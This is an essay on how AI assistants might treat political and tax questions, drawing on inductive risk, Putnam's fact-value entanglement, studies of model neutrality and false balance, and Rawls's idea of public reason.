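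Rudner's objection seems weaker in practice than in principle. Reporting 80% when 75% would be more accurate is a mistake, but usually a less harmful one than saying the money will certainly arrive. Douglas's objection is harder to answer. A final probability does not reveal the choices researchers made about methods and data, and people who use the research cannot adjust for choices they never hear about.

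Advisers also have to put their findings into words or figures that policymakers can use. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that this makes value judgments unavoidable. A revenue forecaster might describe an 80% chance as "likely", give a range, or quote only the central estimate. Each choice makes a different mistake more likely, such as ignoring a real risk or giving up a useful tax because of a small risk.

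Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject this argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They contend that it adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible, and that scientists can choose reasonable standards of evidence without considering social values. They warn that considering those values would encourage wishful thinking and end debates too early. For example, a researcher who wants a wealth tax may think it worse to reject a good tax than to adopt a bad one, and so accept weaker evidence that it would raise a lot of revenue. A researcher who opposes the tax may have the opposite concern and demand stronger evidence. Both would be weighing the consequences of error, but they would reach different conclusions about how much the tax would raise.

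Much like Jeffrey's scientist, an assistant gives the same answer to people with very different amounts at stake. It can assert a claim if the evidence is strong enough for almost anything a user might do with it. If the evidence is strong enough for some users but not others, the assistant should give a range or a probability instead. It still has to judge which claims belong in each group, so Rudner was right that someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.

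### Putnam's case against a sharp division

These examples might suggest that facts and values can't be separated, and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for something close to this. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2004), he describes facts and values as entangled, and his argument relies heavily on words such as "cruel". A historian can use "cruel" to describe an emperor, and the description may be true or false. A parent who calls a child's teacher cruel is both describing the teacher and criticizing him. Philosophers call such words thick ethical concepts, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which convey little about what a person did.

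Putnam argued against splitting "cruel" into a fact, something like "causes deep suffering", and added disapproval. He said that nobody can state the factual part without using "cruel" or a synonym. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anesthesia, but they were not normally being cruel. A person who deliberately corrupts a talented youngster so that the talent is wasted may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam argued that to know which cases belong together, a speaker must be able to see them, at least in imagination, from the point of view of someone who cares about cruelty.

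Putnam also argued that science itself depends on values, because scientists prefer theories that are simple, coherent and plausible, and these preferences are judgments about how people ought to reason. He concluded that value judgments can be reasonable or unreasonable too, not that science is subjective. He thought that strictly separating facts from values does the most harm as a "discussion-stopper", because people say "that's a value judgment" instead of examining the reasons for it. Reiss (2017), in *Fact-value entanglement in positive economics*, makes a similar case about economics, from how economists form concepts to how they accept hypotheses.

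But a distinction can be useful without being sharp. Drivers know when to turn on their headlights even though no exact minute separates day from night. Putnam accepted distinguishing facts from values for particular purposes, but he rejected the dichotomy, the idea that every statement must be one or the other. The Institute for New Economic Thinking takes the same position in the summary of a research project, *Economics*, which recommends that economists recognize the distinction but reject the dichotomy.

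Some philosophers doubt that words like "cruel" prove as much as Putnam thought. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, does not believe the fact-value distinction can be maintained, but thinks this argument against it is too good to be true, because it draws a large philosophical conclusion from the uncontroversial observation that people understand and use such words. Mongin rejects both the view that values are present throughout the social sciences and the opposite view that economists should avoid normative work altogether.

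Facts and values are easier to separate in most tax vocabulary than in "cruel". An assistant can explain a "loophole" by describing the rule, what it costs and whether lawmakers intended it, which leaves out little except the disapproval. This is harder with "exploitation". If a user asks whether a company's owners got rich by exploiting their workers, the assistant can report wages, profits and the workers' other options, but deciding which of these matter already requires some idea of what people owe one another. Putnam's argument is a good reason not to dismiss the question as subjective. The assistant can explain how different ideas of exploitation apply to the case.

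### Stating the condition

When the facts and values in a mixed claim can be separated, a simple repair is to put the value judgment after "if". For example, the mixed claim "The top tax rate should be 73%" becomes the factual claim "If you give no weight to top earners' gains and losses, and their elasticity is 0.25, then the best top rate in this model is about 73%." People who want much lower taxes can accept the second claim because they can reject its condition. Uygun Tunç and Tunç note that some critics of the argument from inductive risk, including Gregor Betz, similarly answer that scientists can state their claims conditionally or spell out the uncertainties.

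Few users could state their value of g, but an assistant can ask in ordinary terms. Would they take $1 from someone who earns $1.2 million if the public gained only 60 cents? What about 40 cents? A user who would go down to 50 cents and no further has a g of 0.5. The assistant can then tell them that the model gives 57% if the elasticity is 0.25 and 40% if it is 0.5, and discuss the evidence for each elasticity.

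The repair doesn't work if the condition is loaded. "If you care about fairness, you should support higher taxes on the rich" assumes that fairness requires higher taxes, but supporters of a flat tax care about fairness too. The condition has to name the disputed standard, as in "If you think people should pay a larger share of their income as they get richer".

The choice of conditions can also favor one side even when every statement is true. An assistant that always started with g at 0 would make 73% seem like the natural answer, and users who repeated the figure would probably leave out the condition. Giving results for two or three quite different weights reduces this problem, though someone still has to choose the weights.

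Some values don't fit into the model. Taller people earn more on average and cannot become shorter to avoid a tax, so simple models of this kind imply that height should be taxed. Almost everyone finds that absurd, because two people with the same income should not owe different amounts just because one is taller. No value of g can represent that objection. The same is true of the view that people have a right to what they earn, because people who hold it object to the government weighing their losses at all. An assistant that offered only a choice of weights would leave them out. It could add a condition that doesn't involve weights, such as "If you think the government may tax people only to pay for services that protect everyone".

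An assistant can also overuse conditions, putting every uncertain assumption after "if" until the statement is impossible to dispute but gives readers no information about the world. Conditions are useful for value judgments and unsettled facts. However, "If the Federal Reserve's estimates are right, American wealth is highly concentrated" casts doubt on a settled claim.

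## Neutrality between political positions as a norm for assistants

An assistant can discuss a value judgment without endorsing it by putting it after "if". This is one thing people mean when they ask for a neutral answer, but they can mean several others, and an answer can be neutral in one sense and not in another.

### Four kinds of neutrality

Political philosophers developed most of these distinctions while arguing about governments. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten asks when a state favors some "conceptions of the good" (views about how to live) and separates a policy's aim, justification and effects. The same distinctions apply to how assistants treat political positions.

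An answer is neutral in aim if nobody designed it to help one side. It is neutral in justification if the reasons for giving it do not include a judgment that one side's values are better. It is neutral in effect if it does not help one side more than the other, and neutral in presentation if it gives each side equal space and the same tone.

Suppose a user asks what share of federal income tax the richest Americans pay, and the assistant accurately replies that the top 1% of filers paid 40.4% in 2007. The answer is neutral in aim and justification if the assistant would have given the figure whichever side it helped. But it probably makes some readers less keen to raise taxes on the rich, so it isn't neutral in effect. It also fails a strict test of equal space, because it includes nothing that supports higher taxes. Adding the also accurate figure that the same group received 23.5% of all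 income would change the effect.

Accurate answers can also fail neutrality of aim. For example, a developer who wanted lower taxes could make an assistant always quote the 40.4% figure and never the 23.5% figure.

Patten thinks the usual versions of neutrality are either too strict or too lax. Neutrality of effects is too strict because almost every policy makes some ways of life easier than others. Informative answers about taxes rarely have neutral effects either. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification are too lax because they can permit obvious favoritism. For example, a government might give the majority's church official status only to strengthen its own authority, without judging that the religion is true. Its aim and justification would count as neutral even though it plainly favored one religion. Similarly, a company might make its assistant praise the governing party's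 tax plans only to win contracts.

Patten proposes neutrality of treatment instead, under which a state must accommodate rival ways of life equally. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25% breaks this rule, even if it intends no harm and nobody changes how they live. A town that lets any group book a field for its favorite sport follows the rule, even if it has too few cricketers for a game. An assistant would follow it by holding both sides to the same standard of evidence and making each side's case with equal willingness, even if the answers differ in length and influence. This kind of neutrality seems the most useful for assistants, partly because researchers can test it by swapping the sides.

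### Measuring how assistants present each side

*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared how 11 models argued for and against various proposals. When the two responses were not even-handed, they favored the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. The models also hedged more when arguing the "con" side. The "pro" side was not always left or always right, so the result shows unequal treatment but not a consistent political lean. Changing the language of the prompt also moved the models' neutral point more than switching to a different model did, which makes it hard to set that point once for all languages.

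An answer can also mention both sides and still favor one. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, looked for this in 6,645 answers from eight models to questions on 28 disputed topics. Using a professional debater's list of the main arguments for and against each proposal, they measured how many of each side's arguments a model asserted, which it kept when it had to be brief, and how many words it gave them. On all three measures, every model leaned left on economic topics and libertarian on social ones.

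Only nine of the topics were economic, so the result is weak evidence about taxes in particular. The comparison also starts from lists with roughly equal numbers of arguments on each side, though the two sides' arguments may not have equal merit. If an argument relies on a false claim about what a tax would do, an assistant should give it less weight. The measurements can show that a model emphasizes one side, but not how much of that emphasis the evidence justifies.

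### Wikipedia's rule

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors are supposed to cover the significant views on a subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not equally or by how many editors or members of the public hold them. Editors generally leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. They are supposed to attribute opinions to the people who hold them but state uncontested facts directly, because attributing a fact to someone makes it look like an opinion.

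Wikipedia's rule works well for empirical claims about inequality. Two teams of respected economists disagree about how much top income shares have risen after taxes and benefits, so an assistant following the rule would give both substantial space. It would give little or none to someone who denied that American wealth is highly concentrated.

The rule is harder to apply to value claims. The surveyed economists agreed by 86% to 14% that US incomes should be more equal, counting those who added a proviso. An assistant that treated economists' writings as its reliable sources might give the egalitarian view six times as much space as the opposing one. But economists have no special authority on fairness, and the public was more evenly divided in YouGov's March 2026 poll on whether the government should try to reduce the wealth gap.

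Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, suggest including positions according to how many people hold them. If an answer has room for four positions, it should represent any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. This rule is better suited to value claims and would be a poor one for facts, because a quarter of the public can be wrong about the size of a tax. An assistant could reasonably weigh positions by expert support for empirical claims and by public support for value claims. Stray and colleagues also point out that an assistant has a harder job than Wikipedia's editors, because it has to decide which views are fringe for any question a user asks, rather than for a limited set of articles.

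### Three reasons for neutrality

Supporters of neutrality often start from respect for users' judgment. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note that neutrality leaves people free to decide for themselves, and that it is hard to know which of several conflicting views is best. A user has as much right as an assistant's developer to decide whether a wealth tax is fair.

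This is a good reason to leave value judgments to the user, but not to hold back facts. A Californian deciding how to vote on Proposition 40 could judge it better after hearing both the high and the low revenue estimates. Some users also want an opinion. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues liked an answer on gun control because it took a position "without trying to sugar-coat it".

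Another reason for neutrality is that a popular assistant can influence many people. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes, even when nobody intended to persuade them.

However, an assistant that presents a settled claim as controversial misleads just as many people as one that takes sides. Fisher and colleagues also describe an alternative in which many assistants with different slants compete, as newspapers do, and users compare them or choose the one they like. They acknowledge this would not work yet because most models lean the same way.

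Neutrality might also earn trust across parties, which Stray and colleagues argue is its purpose. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several that rival groups use against one another.

But trust is only valuable if the assistant deserves it. An assistant might win trust by leaving out whatever either party dislikes. Even a fair assistant might not win it, because people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

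In all three reasons, neutrality is a means to something else. Patten calls this kind of neutrality a "downstream" value. In Patten's account, a state should be neutral because people deserve a fair opportunity to live by their own values, a weighty reason that other considerations can outweigh. If an assistant should be neutral out of respect for users' judgment, it should not hide relevant facts to stay neutral.

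### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be completely neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it favors some views over others. There is also no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is a political position too. If one party wants no wealth tax and another wants a 5% tax, a recommendation of 2.5% is a third position that both may oppose. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether an assistant is neutral, since its effects are hard to predict and its developers' intentions are hard to know.

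They add technical reasons. Developers train models on human-written text and human ratings, and both contain biases. Models also generate their answers partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

These arguments are strongest against neutrality of effect. Patten can accept that neutrality rests on non-neutral values, because a downstream value is meant to rest on other values. The point about moderate views is a good reason not to recommend 2.5%, but an assistant can describe the options without recommending any. Fisher and colleagues also concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. They do not want developers to give up on neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose ways to approximate it.

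### Four ways to approximate neutrality

Four of the techniques that Fisher and colleagues propose apply to individual answers. Refusal means declining to answer. Avoidance means saying something related without answering the question. Reasonable pluralism, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, means presenting all the reasonable views. Output transparency means giving a slanted answer but labeling the slant. The table applies each technique to the question "Should the US tax billionaires' wealth?" and gives Fisher and colleagues' ratings.

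| Technique | Possible answer | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't discuss political questions." | Safety, clarity, fairness | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | "Wealth is the value of what a person owns, minus debts." | Usefulness, safety, fairness | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | "Supporters say huge fortunes give their owners too much power. Opponents say the tax would be hard to enforce and would discourage investment." | Usefulness, fairness, user control | Safety, clarity |
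| Output transparency | "Yes, because huge fortunes give their owners too much power. This answer puts equality ahead of property rights, and many people would disagree." | Usefulness, clarity, user control | Safety, fairness |

An assistant that refused to discuss wealth taxes but discussed tax cuts would be biased overall, even if each refusal looked neutral in a single conversation. Refusing would also leave users without facts that nobody disputes. Evasive answers can unintentionally suggest an opinion. If an assistant replied only that the US has no federal wealth tax, some users might take that as approval of current law.

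Reasonable pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. An answer about billionaires might include the view that nobody should own $1 billion, or the view that all taxation is theft, but an answer that included every view would be too long to read. Presenting views side by side can also make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. Output transparency avoids that problem, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people who know about the bias.

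Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers could use a decision tree to choose a technique for each question. For tax questions, choosing a technique for each claim would often work better. In answering the billionaire question, an assistant should use pluralism about fairness, give a range for the likely revenue and state directly how concentrated wealth is. An assistant that used pluralism throughout would present the settled parts as matters of opinion. Fisher and colleagues saw something similar in tests of models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several views in response to 68.8% of their questions about universal human rights, which they thought deserved direct answers.

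### Neutrality as balanced approval

Stray and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking people on each side what they think of an answer. They define the neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". An answer qualifies only if no other answer would get more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the qualifying one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

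The researchers tested this on 20 American political issues, including whether to increase taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted. One of the tax questions was "Why are so many people against taxing the wealthy?" Five models answered each question in their usual way. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a paragraph of the same length for each side and ended with a sentence or two on the trade-offs.

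The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer or the AI that wrote it, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table shows the average for each side across all 20 issues, and how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

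| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

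Grok's usual answers show why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides liked them about equally on average, but both liked the balanced answers more. Approval also differed between issues. On taxing the wealthy, for example, the conservative side liked Grok's answers more than the other side did.

People approved of balanced answers surprisingly close to as much as answers that argued for their own views, with average approval only about 0.06 lower on each political side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion for conservatives, because some people disliked seeing the other side included at all. Approval was also correlated with trust and willingness to use the AI again, so a neutral assistant need not be unpopular.

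The paper describes these approval rates as high, which is generous. A score of 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so the balanced answers averaged slightly below "agree". The participants were judging answers to other people's questions, and might have been less patient with a balanced answer to their own. The study also compared only eight answers to each question, so better ones may exist.

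### When one side disapproves of a true statement

Stray and colleagues reject a simpler definition of neutrality, under which an assistant never changes anyone's political views, because such an assistant would have to hide exactly the facts most likely to change a user's mind. For example, a user might support a wealth tax only because they think owners won't respond to it. Every study discussed above found that owners do respond, but an assistant forbidden to persuade would have to withhold those studies, and the user would keep their opinion only because they didn't know about the evidence.

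A related problem is that balanced approval can favor a misleading answer. Suppose a user asks whether the top 1%'s share of pretax income has risen since 1980. An assistant could say "Yes", which is settled, or "Economists disagree", which is misleading because they disagree only about the size of the rise. Imagine that people who want higher taxes on the wealthy give "Yes" a score of 0.80 and their opponents give it 0.50, while both groups give "Economists disagree" 0.65. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so maximum equal approval selects the misleading answer, because the gap between its two scores is smaller.

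Stray and colleagues anticipate the objection that approval is not the same as truth. They chose issues that depend on values, and they argue that most real controversies involve values at some point. They also hypothesize that people will mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push assistants towards accuracy, but they leave this for later research.

It is plausible when the people on the losing side know enough to notice the mistake. In the example, a supporter of higher taxes who had read the research would give "Economists disagree" a low score, but one who hadn't might find it reasonable. No one would mark down a mistake that both sides believe.

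A safer method would be to rule out inaccurate answers first and use approval only to choose among the rest. "Yes, although estimates of the rise range from about 4 to 8 percentage points" is as true as "Yes" and might annoy opponents less. Their disapproval can also be a sign that the wording is loaded or a relevant fact is missing. If the assistant checks and finds neither problem, it should keep the statement.

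### False balance and Koehler's experiments

An assistant might instead try to satisfy everyone by following each finding with a dissenting comment. Journalists have long done this, and *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) observes that false balance often comes from an honest wish to be fair. A common remedy is to quote both sides but also tell readers what most experts think. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether that is enough, using votes and comments from the Clark Center's US panel of economists.

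Koehler recruited 402 Americans online and analyzed the answers of 393. Each saw one of four statements and the percentages of panelists who agreed with it, were uncertain or disagreed.

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
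| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from a panelist who agreed and one from a panelist who disagreed, each labeled as agreeing or disagreeing. Everyone then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen panelists would share an opinion, and predicted how 20 more economists would answer.

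Even with the exact percentages on the same screen, participants who read the comments distinguished less clearly between the statements that most panelists accepted and those that divided the panel (p = 0.001). Nearly all the difference came from the carbon tax and taxi statements, where the comments made the panel seem more divided than it was. The comments also made people less likely to say that economists agreed enough on those two statements to guide government policy.

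In three further experiments, about 800 people estimated films' overall review scores from counts of good, mixed and bad reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews were worse at telling apart films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics. The effect was larger when participants had to rate each excerpt first, which suggests that paying attention to the excerpts makes the distortion worse.

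The effects were fairly small, and only two of the economic statements had strong agreement. One of the three measures, the prediction about 20 more economists, did not show a clear effect by itself. Koehler also chose subjects on which few people have strong feelings, so the results may not apply to a wealth tax, on which many readers already hold a firm position.

It is unclear why the comments had this effect. People may not discount a dissenter's comment enough, even when they know how few experts share that opinion. They may also picture the debate as one person against another, or become less certain about everything when they see experts disagree. In the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), Koehler warns that voters may depart from expert opinion because they can't tell where most experts stand, not only because they reject expertise.

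Correcting that mistake might not change many votes. Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, told Americans how economists' opinions were distributed on five policy issues and found only small to moderate changes in people's own views. Public trust in economists was lukewarm. An assistant should still describe expert opinion accurately.

In the Clark Center's poll on a wealth tax, for example, only three panelists disagreed that the tax would be much harder to enforce than existing taxes. Koehler's results suggest that if an assistant quoted one economist from each side, readers would think the panel was more divided than it was, even if they saw the totals. An assistant should not add a dissenting comment merely to look fair, but one of the three was Emmanuel Saez, and a user may want to know why he disagreed. The assistant could begin with the totals, explain the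 majority's reasons and then describe Saez as a well-informed dissenter.

Assistants do not always resort to false balance when users push them. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who were skeptical about science, and none became more likely to treat the two sides as equal. One model, Llama, stressed the scientific consensus more strongly. Users who doubt findings about inequality might get a different response, since economists agree on fewer things and the findings have more obvious political uses.

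*NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems report news, includes a standard of neutrality. Under this standard, a model should give balanced answers to questions about what ought to be done, but correct a false assumption in a user's question without overcorrecting. If a user asks "Why do the rich pay no income tax?", the assistant should say that the top 1% pay a large share of it, though some very rich people owe little in some years. It would overcorrect if it then argued that the rich already pay enough.

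## Public reason as a norm for assistants

An assistant that treats both sides alike still has to decide which reasons it can rely on. Public reason is the norm that political claims should rest on grounds all reasonable citizens could accept. Suppose a senator says the US should tax billionaires because Jesus told a rich man to sell what he owned and give to the poor. That gives an atheist no reason to accept the tax. If the senator says instead that billion-dollar fortunes buy political influence other citizens lack, the argument meets the norm because people of any religion can weigh it, including those who end up opposing the tax.

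The American philosopher John Rawls set out the best-known version of public reason in *Political Liberalism* (2005), first published in 1993, and revised it in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997).

### Who must use public reason, and when

Rawls began with what he called the fact of reasonable pluralism, a phrase Fisher and colleagues later borrowed for one of their techniques. In a free society, reasonable people will always hold conflicting religions and moral philosophies, yet they share the power to make laws that bind everyone. Rawls therefore proposed a criterion of reciprocity, which requires people who propose terms for living together to think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, without manipulation or domination. It isn't enough for others to understand the reasons. Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553,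 could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could reasonably have expected him to accept those reasons.

Rawls's norm of public reason applies to government officials, candidates for office and their campaign managers, and most strictly to judges. Other citizens follow it by asking which laws they would support if they were legislators, and by rejecting officials who ignore it. Rawls considered this a moral duty rather than a legal one, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech.

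Public reason also covers only some questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that Rawls applied it to "constitutional essentials", such as voting rules and basic liberties, and "matters of basic justice", which include the principles for distributing income and wealth. He thought most legislation fell outside both groups, though tax laws often touch on them, and that questions put to a referendum are rarely fundamental. On that view, Californians could probably have voted on Proposition 40 for purely religious reasons. But critics doubt that anyone can draw this line, since almost everything a government does affects people's rights or resources. A tax meant to replace $100 billion of health funding, for example, is hard to classify.

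Even on fundamental questions, people can bring in their religion, provided they also give public reasons in due course. A politician can tell the story of the Good Samaritan in support of a welfare program, then argue that citizens need food and medical care to use their freedoms. Rawls held secular moral philosophies to the same requirement. An argument for taxing the rich that depends on utilitarianism as a complete theory of morality needs to be backed by public reasons just as much as one from the Gospels.

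He also excluded the idea that income should match people's moral worth. Neither "Billionaires are greedy, so they deserve to lose their money" nor "Billionaires are rich because they are better people" is a public reason. An argument that everyone should have a fair chance to qualify for well-paid jobs is acceptable, because it concerns how institutions treat citizens and doesn't require judging anyone's character.

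### Why reasonable people disagree

Rawls used the term "burdens of judgment" for the sources of reasonable disagreement. They include the difficulty of weighing different kinds of evidence and values, and he thought they affected beliefs about facts as well as decisions about what to do.

People may disagree about a wealth tax for several reasons. Economists have to judge how far the experience of a Swiss canton applies to California. Two voters may both care about liberty and equality but weigh them differently. "Fair share" is vague enough for people to apply it differently to the same tax bill. Someone who has built a company and someone who has lost their health insurance will probably worry about different risks.

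The burdens of judgment explain only some disagreements. An assistant should correct a user who mistakenly thinks the poorest half of Americans own most of the country's wealth. But a user who expects more billionaires to leave than Emmanuel Saez does may have weighed incomplete evidence differently.

### The rule on science and economics

Public reason also limits the factual claims that people can use to justify laws on fundamental questions. In *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, Klosko quotes the rule from the sixth lecture of *Political Liberalism*. The rule allows common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science, when these are not controversial". Rawls excluded "elaborate economic theories of general equilibrium" if they are in dispute.

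A general equilibrium model calculates how a change in one market spreads to others. For a wealth tax, it might predict less investment, then lower productivity, then lower wages. Economists may dispute the assumptions behind each step. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons for the laws the state forces them to obey. Few citizens could check such a model, and those who disliked its result could fairly cite the economists who reject it.

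Under this rule, an official could use settled findings, such as the high concentration of American wealth and the fact that owners respond to wealth taxes. But an official arguing for or against the tax as a matter of basic justice could not rely on disputed assumptions, such as Saez's that California would lose only 10% of the revenue to avoidance, or the Hoover economists' that departing billionaires would never return.

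### A social minimum and the difference principle

The same concern about disputed facts affected how Rawls classified two principles about the poor. He counted a social minimum, which guarantees that everyone's basic needs are met, as a constitutional essential. He did not count his difference principle as one, though he believed in both. Under the difference principle, inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice* treats it as undeniable that his decision was linked to the greater controversy over principles like the difference principle.

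Rawls thought the essentials were more urgent, that people were more likely to agree on them, and that it was easier to tell whether a society had met them. Officials can count how many people lack food or shelter, but to apply the difference principle, they would have to estimate how the poorest would fare under every alternative set of taxes.

People who agree about justice can still favor different tax rates, as the top tax rate formula from the section on mixed claims shows. Suppose two economists accept the difference principle, and all the extra revenue would go to the poorest people. Both should then give no weight to an extra dollar for top earners, which sets g at 0. If one believes the elasticity is 0.25 and the other believes it is 0.5, the first will favor a top rate of 73% and the second a top rate of 57%.

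Taxes to pay for a social minimum are therefore easier to defend with public reasons than taxes to raise the position of the poor as far as possible. Both defenses still involve value claims. A user can ask why anyone is entitled to a minimum, and an assistant shouldn't answer as if Rawls's classification settled the question.

### Disagreement about justice

Rawls thought a government should not impose a religion, because reasonable people disagree about religion. Critics who raise the asymmetry objection ask why disagreement should rule out a state church but not a redistributive tax, since reasonable people disagree about economic justice too. Some think people are entitled to keep whatever they earn through voluntary trade, while others think nobody deserves the talents that made those earnings possible.

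The political philosopher Jonathan Quong replies that these are different kinds of disagreement. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (2014) explains that Quong calls a disagreement foundational if the two sides share no premises that could serve as a common standard. In a justificatory disagreement, they share such premises but reach different conclusions. An atheist and a strict Calvinist may have no common standard for deciding whether people should keep the Sabbath. Two citizens who both see society as fair cooperation between free and equal people can disagree about a wealth tax, but each can recognize that the other appeals to something important. Quong argues that reasonable citizens' disagreements about justice are justificatory, so a law can rest on reasons they all recognize even if some vote against it.

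*The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* concludes that this reply fails and that political liberals, as philosophers call Rawls's followers, have no good alternative. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* argues that reasonable people can disagree even about reciprocity, the commitment that was supposed to give them common ground. Klosko's related complaint is that Rawls assumed ideas such as free and equal citizenship were implicit in the culture of liberal societies, but never showed that most citizens held them or understood them in the same way.

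Quong's reply works fairly well for disputes over whether a more equal distribution is worth slower growth, since most people care about both. It works less well for someone who thinks all redistributive taxation is theft. Rawls required any reasonable political view to include measures that give every citizen adequate means to use their freedoms. A libertarian who rejects all such measures is outside the group whose agreement counts, so the theory avoids a foundational disagreement partly by how it defines "reasonable".

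A government may need a boundary like that because it has to pass some tax law, but an assistant doesn't need one. If an assistant used Rawls's boundary to decide whose views to present, it would in effect tell some users that their view of property is unreasonable, which is part of what people dispute when they argue about taxes. It can report the libertarian view and the reasons for it without deciding whether the view belongs inside the boundary.

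### Uncontroversial among experts or among the public

Another problem is that Rawls never explained when science counts as "uncontroversial", or why uncontroversial science should have a special status, as Jønch-Clausen and Kappel point out in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016). They looked for a justification within his theory and concluded that none was available to him.

If he meant uncontroversial among the public, people could make a finding unusable by refusing to believe it. If enough voters decided that the Federal Reserve had invented its wealth statistics, officials could no longer cite the concentration of wealth to justify a tax, however good the statistics were. A political party that disliked a finding would have a reason to spread doubts about it.

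If public reason requires only that science be uncontroversial among experts, the state can force people to obey laws based on science they reject. Kappel discusses this problem in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021), using examples such as climate science, evolution and vaccines. Objectors may seem sincere, rational and well informed, so a defender of public reason can't simply dismiss them as ignorant. Most citizens also can't check the research themselves. *Does public justification face an expert problem?* examines that difficulty in light of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments relied heavily on scientific advice.

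One defense of the expert reading rests on the kind of acceptance public reason requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places public reason between consent and truth. The standard is what people would accept "at some level of idealization", for example if they reasoned carefully from good information, so not everybody has to actually agree. A voter who has never seen any wealth statistics therefore can't veto them. This helps with uninformed objections, but less with the informed ones that worry Kappel.

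Badano and Bonotti offer another defense in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*. They distinguish reasons that everyone shares from accessible reasons, which are roughly those that people can assess by common standards even if they don't accept them. They argue that requiring reasons to be accessible leaves much more room for science than requiring them to be shared. For example, Auten and Splinter's conclusion from random tax audits is accessible to Saez and Zucman, who reject it but can understand why someone would use that method and explain what they think it misses.

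Philosophers have also disagreed about how firm a scientific claim has to be for use in public reason. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason Liberalism and the Certification of Scientific Claims*, discusses Andrew Reid's work on which claims to treat as "fixed", meaning beyond reasonable disagreement. Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, suggests a less demanding test, which excludes only claims that reject established scientific facts. For example, biologists still disagree about the theory that animals sometimes sacrifice themselves for their group, but Bellolio doesn't think that alone makes the theory unusable.

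The table applies the two rules to claims about wealth taxes, taking "uncontroversial" to mean uncontroversial among experts.

| Claim | Rawls's rule | Bellolio's test |
|---|---|---|
| The richest 1% of Americans own more than the poorest half | Allowed | Allowed |
| Owners respond to wealth taxes | Allowed | Allowed |
| California's tax would have lost only 10% of its revenue to avoidance | Excluded | Allowed |
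| California's tax would have cost the state more than it raised | Excluded | Allowed |
| Owners do not respond to wealth taxes at all | Excluded | Excluded |

Bellolio's test suits public debate better, because both sides can present their estimates and attack each other's. It also fits how an assistant should handle empirical claims. The assistant can assert the claims in the first two rows, report those in the next two along with their assumptions, and correct the last one. The tests of scientific agreement described earlier can help it sort the claims.

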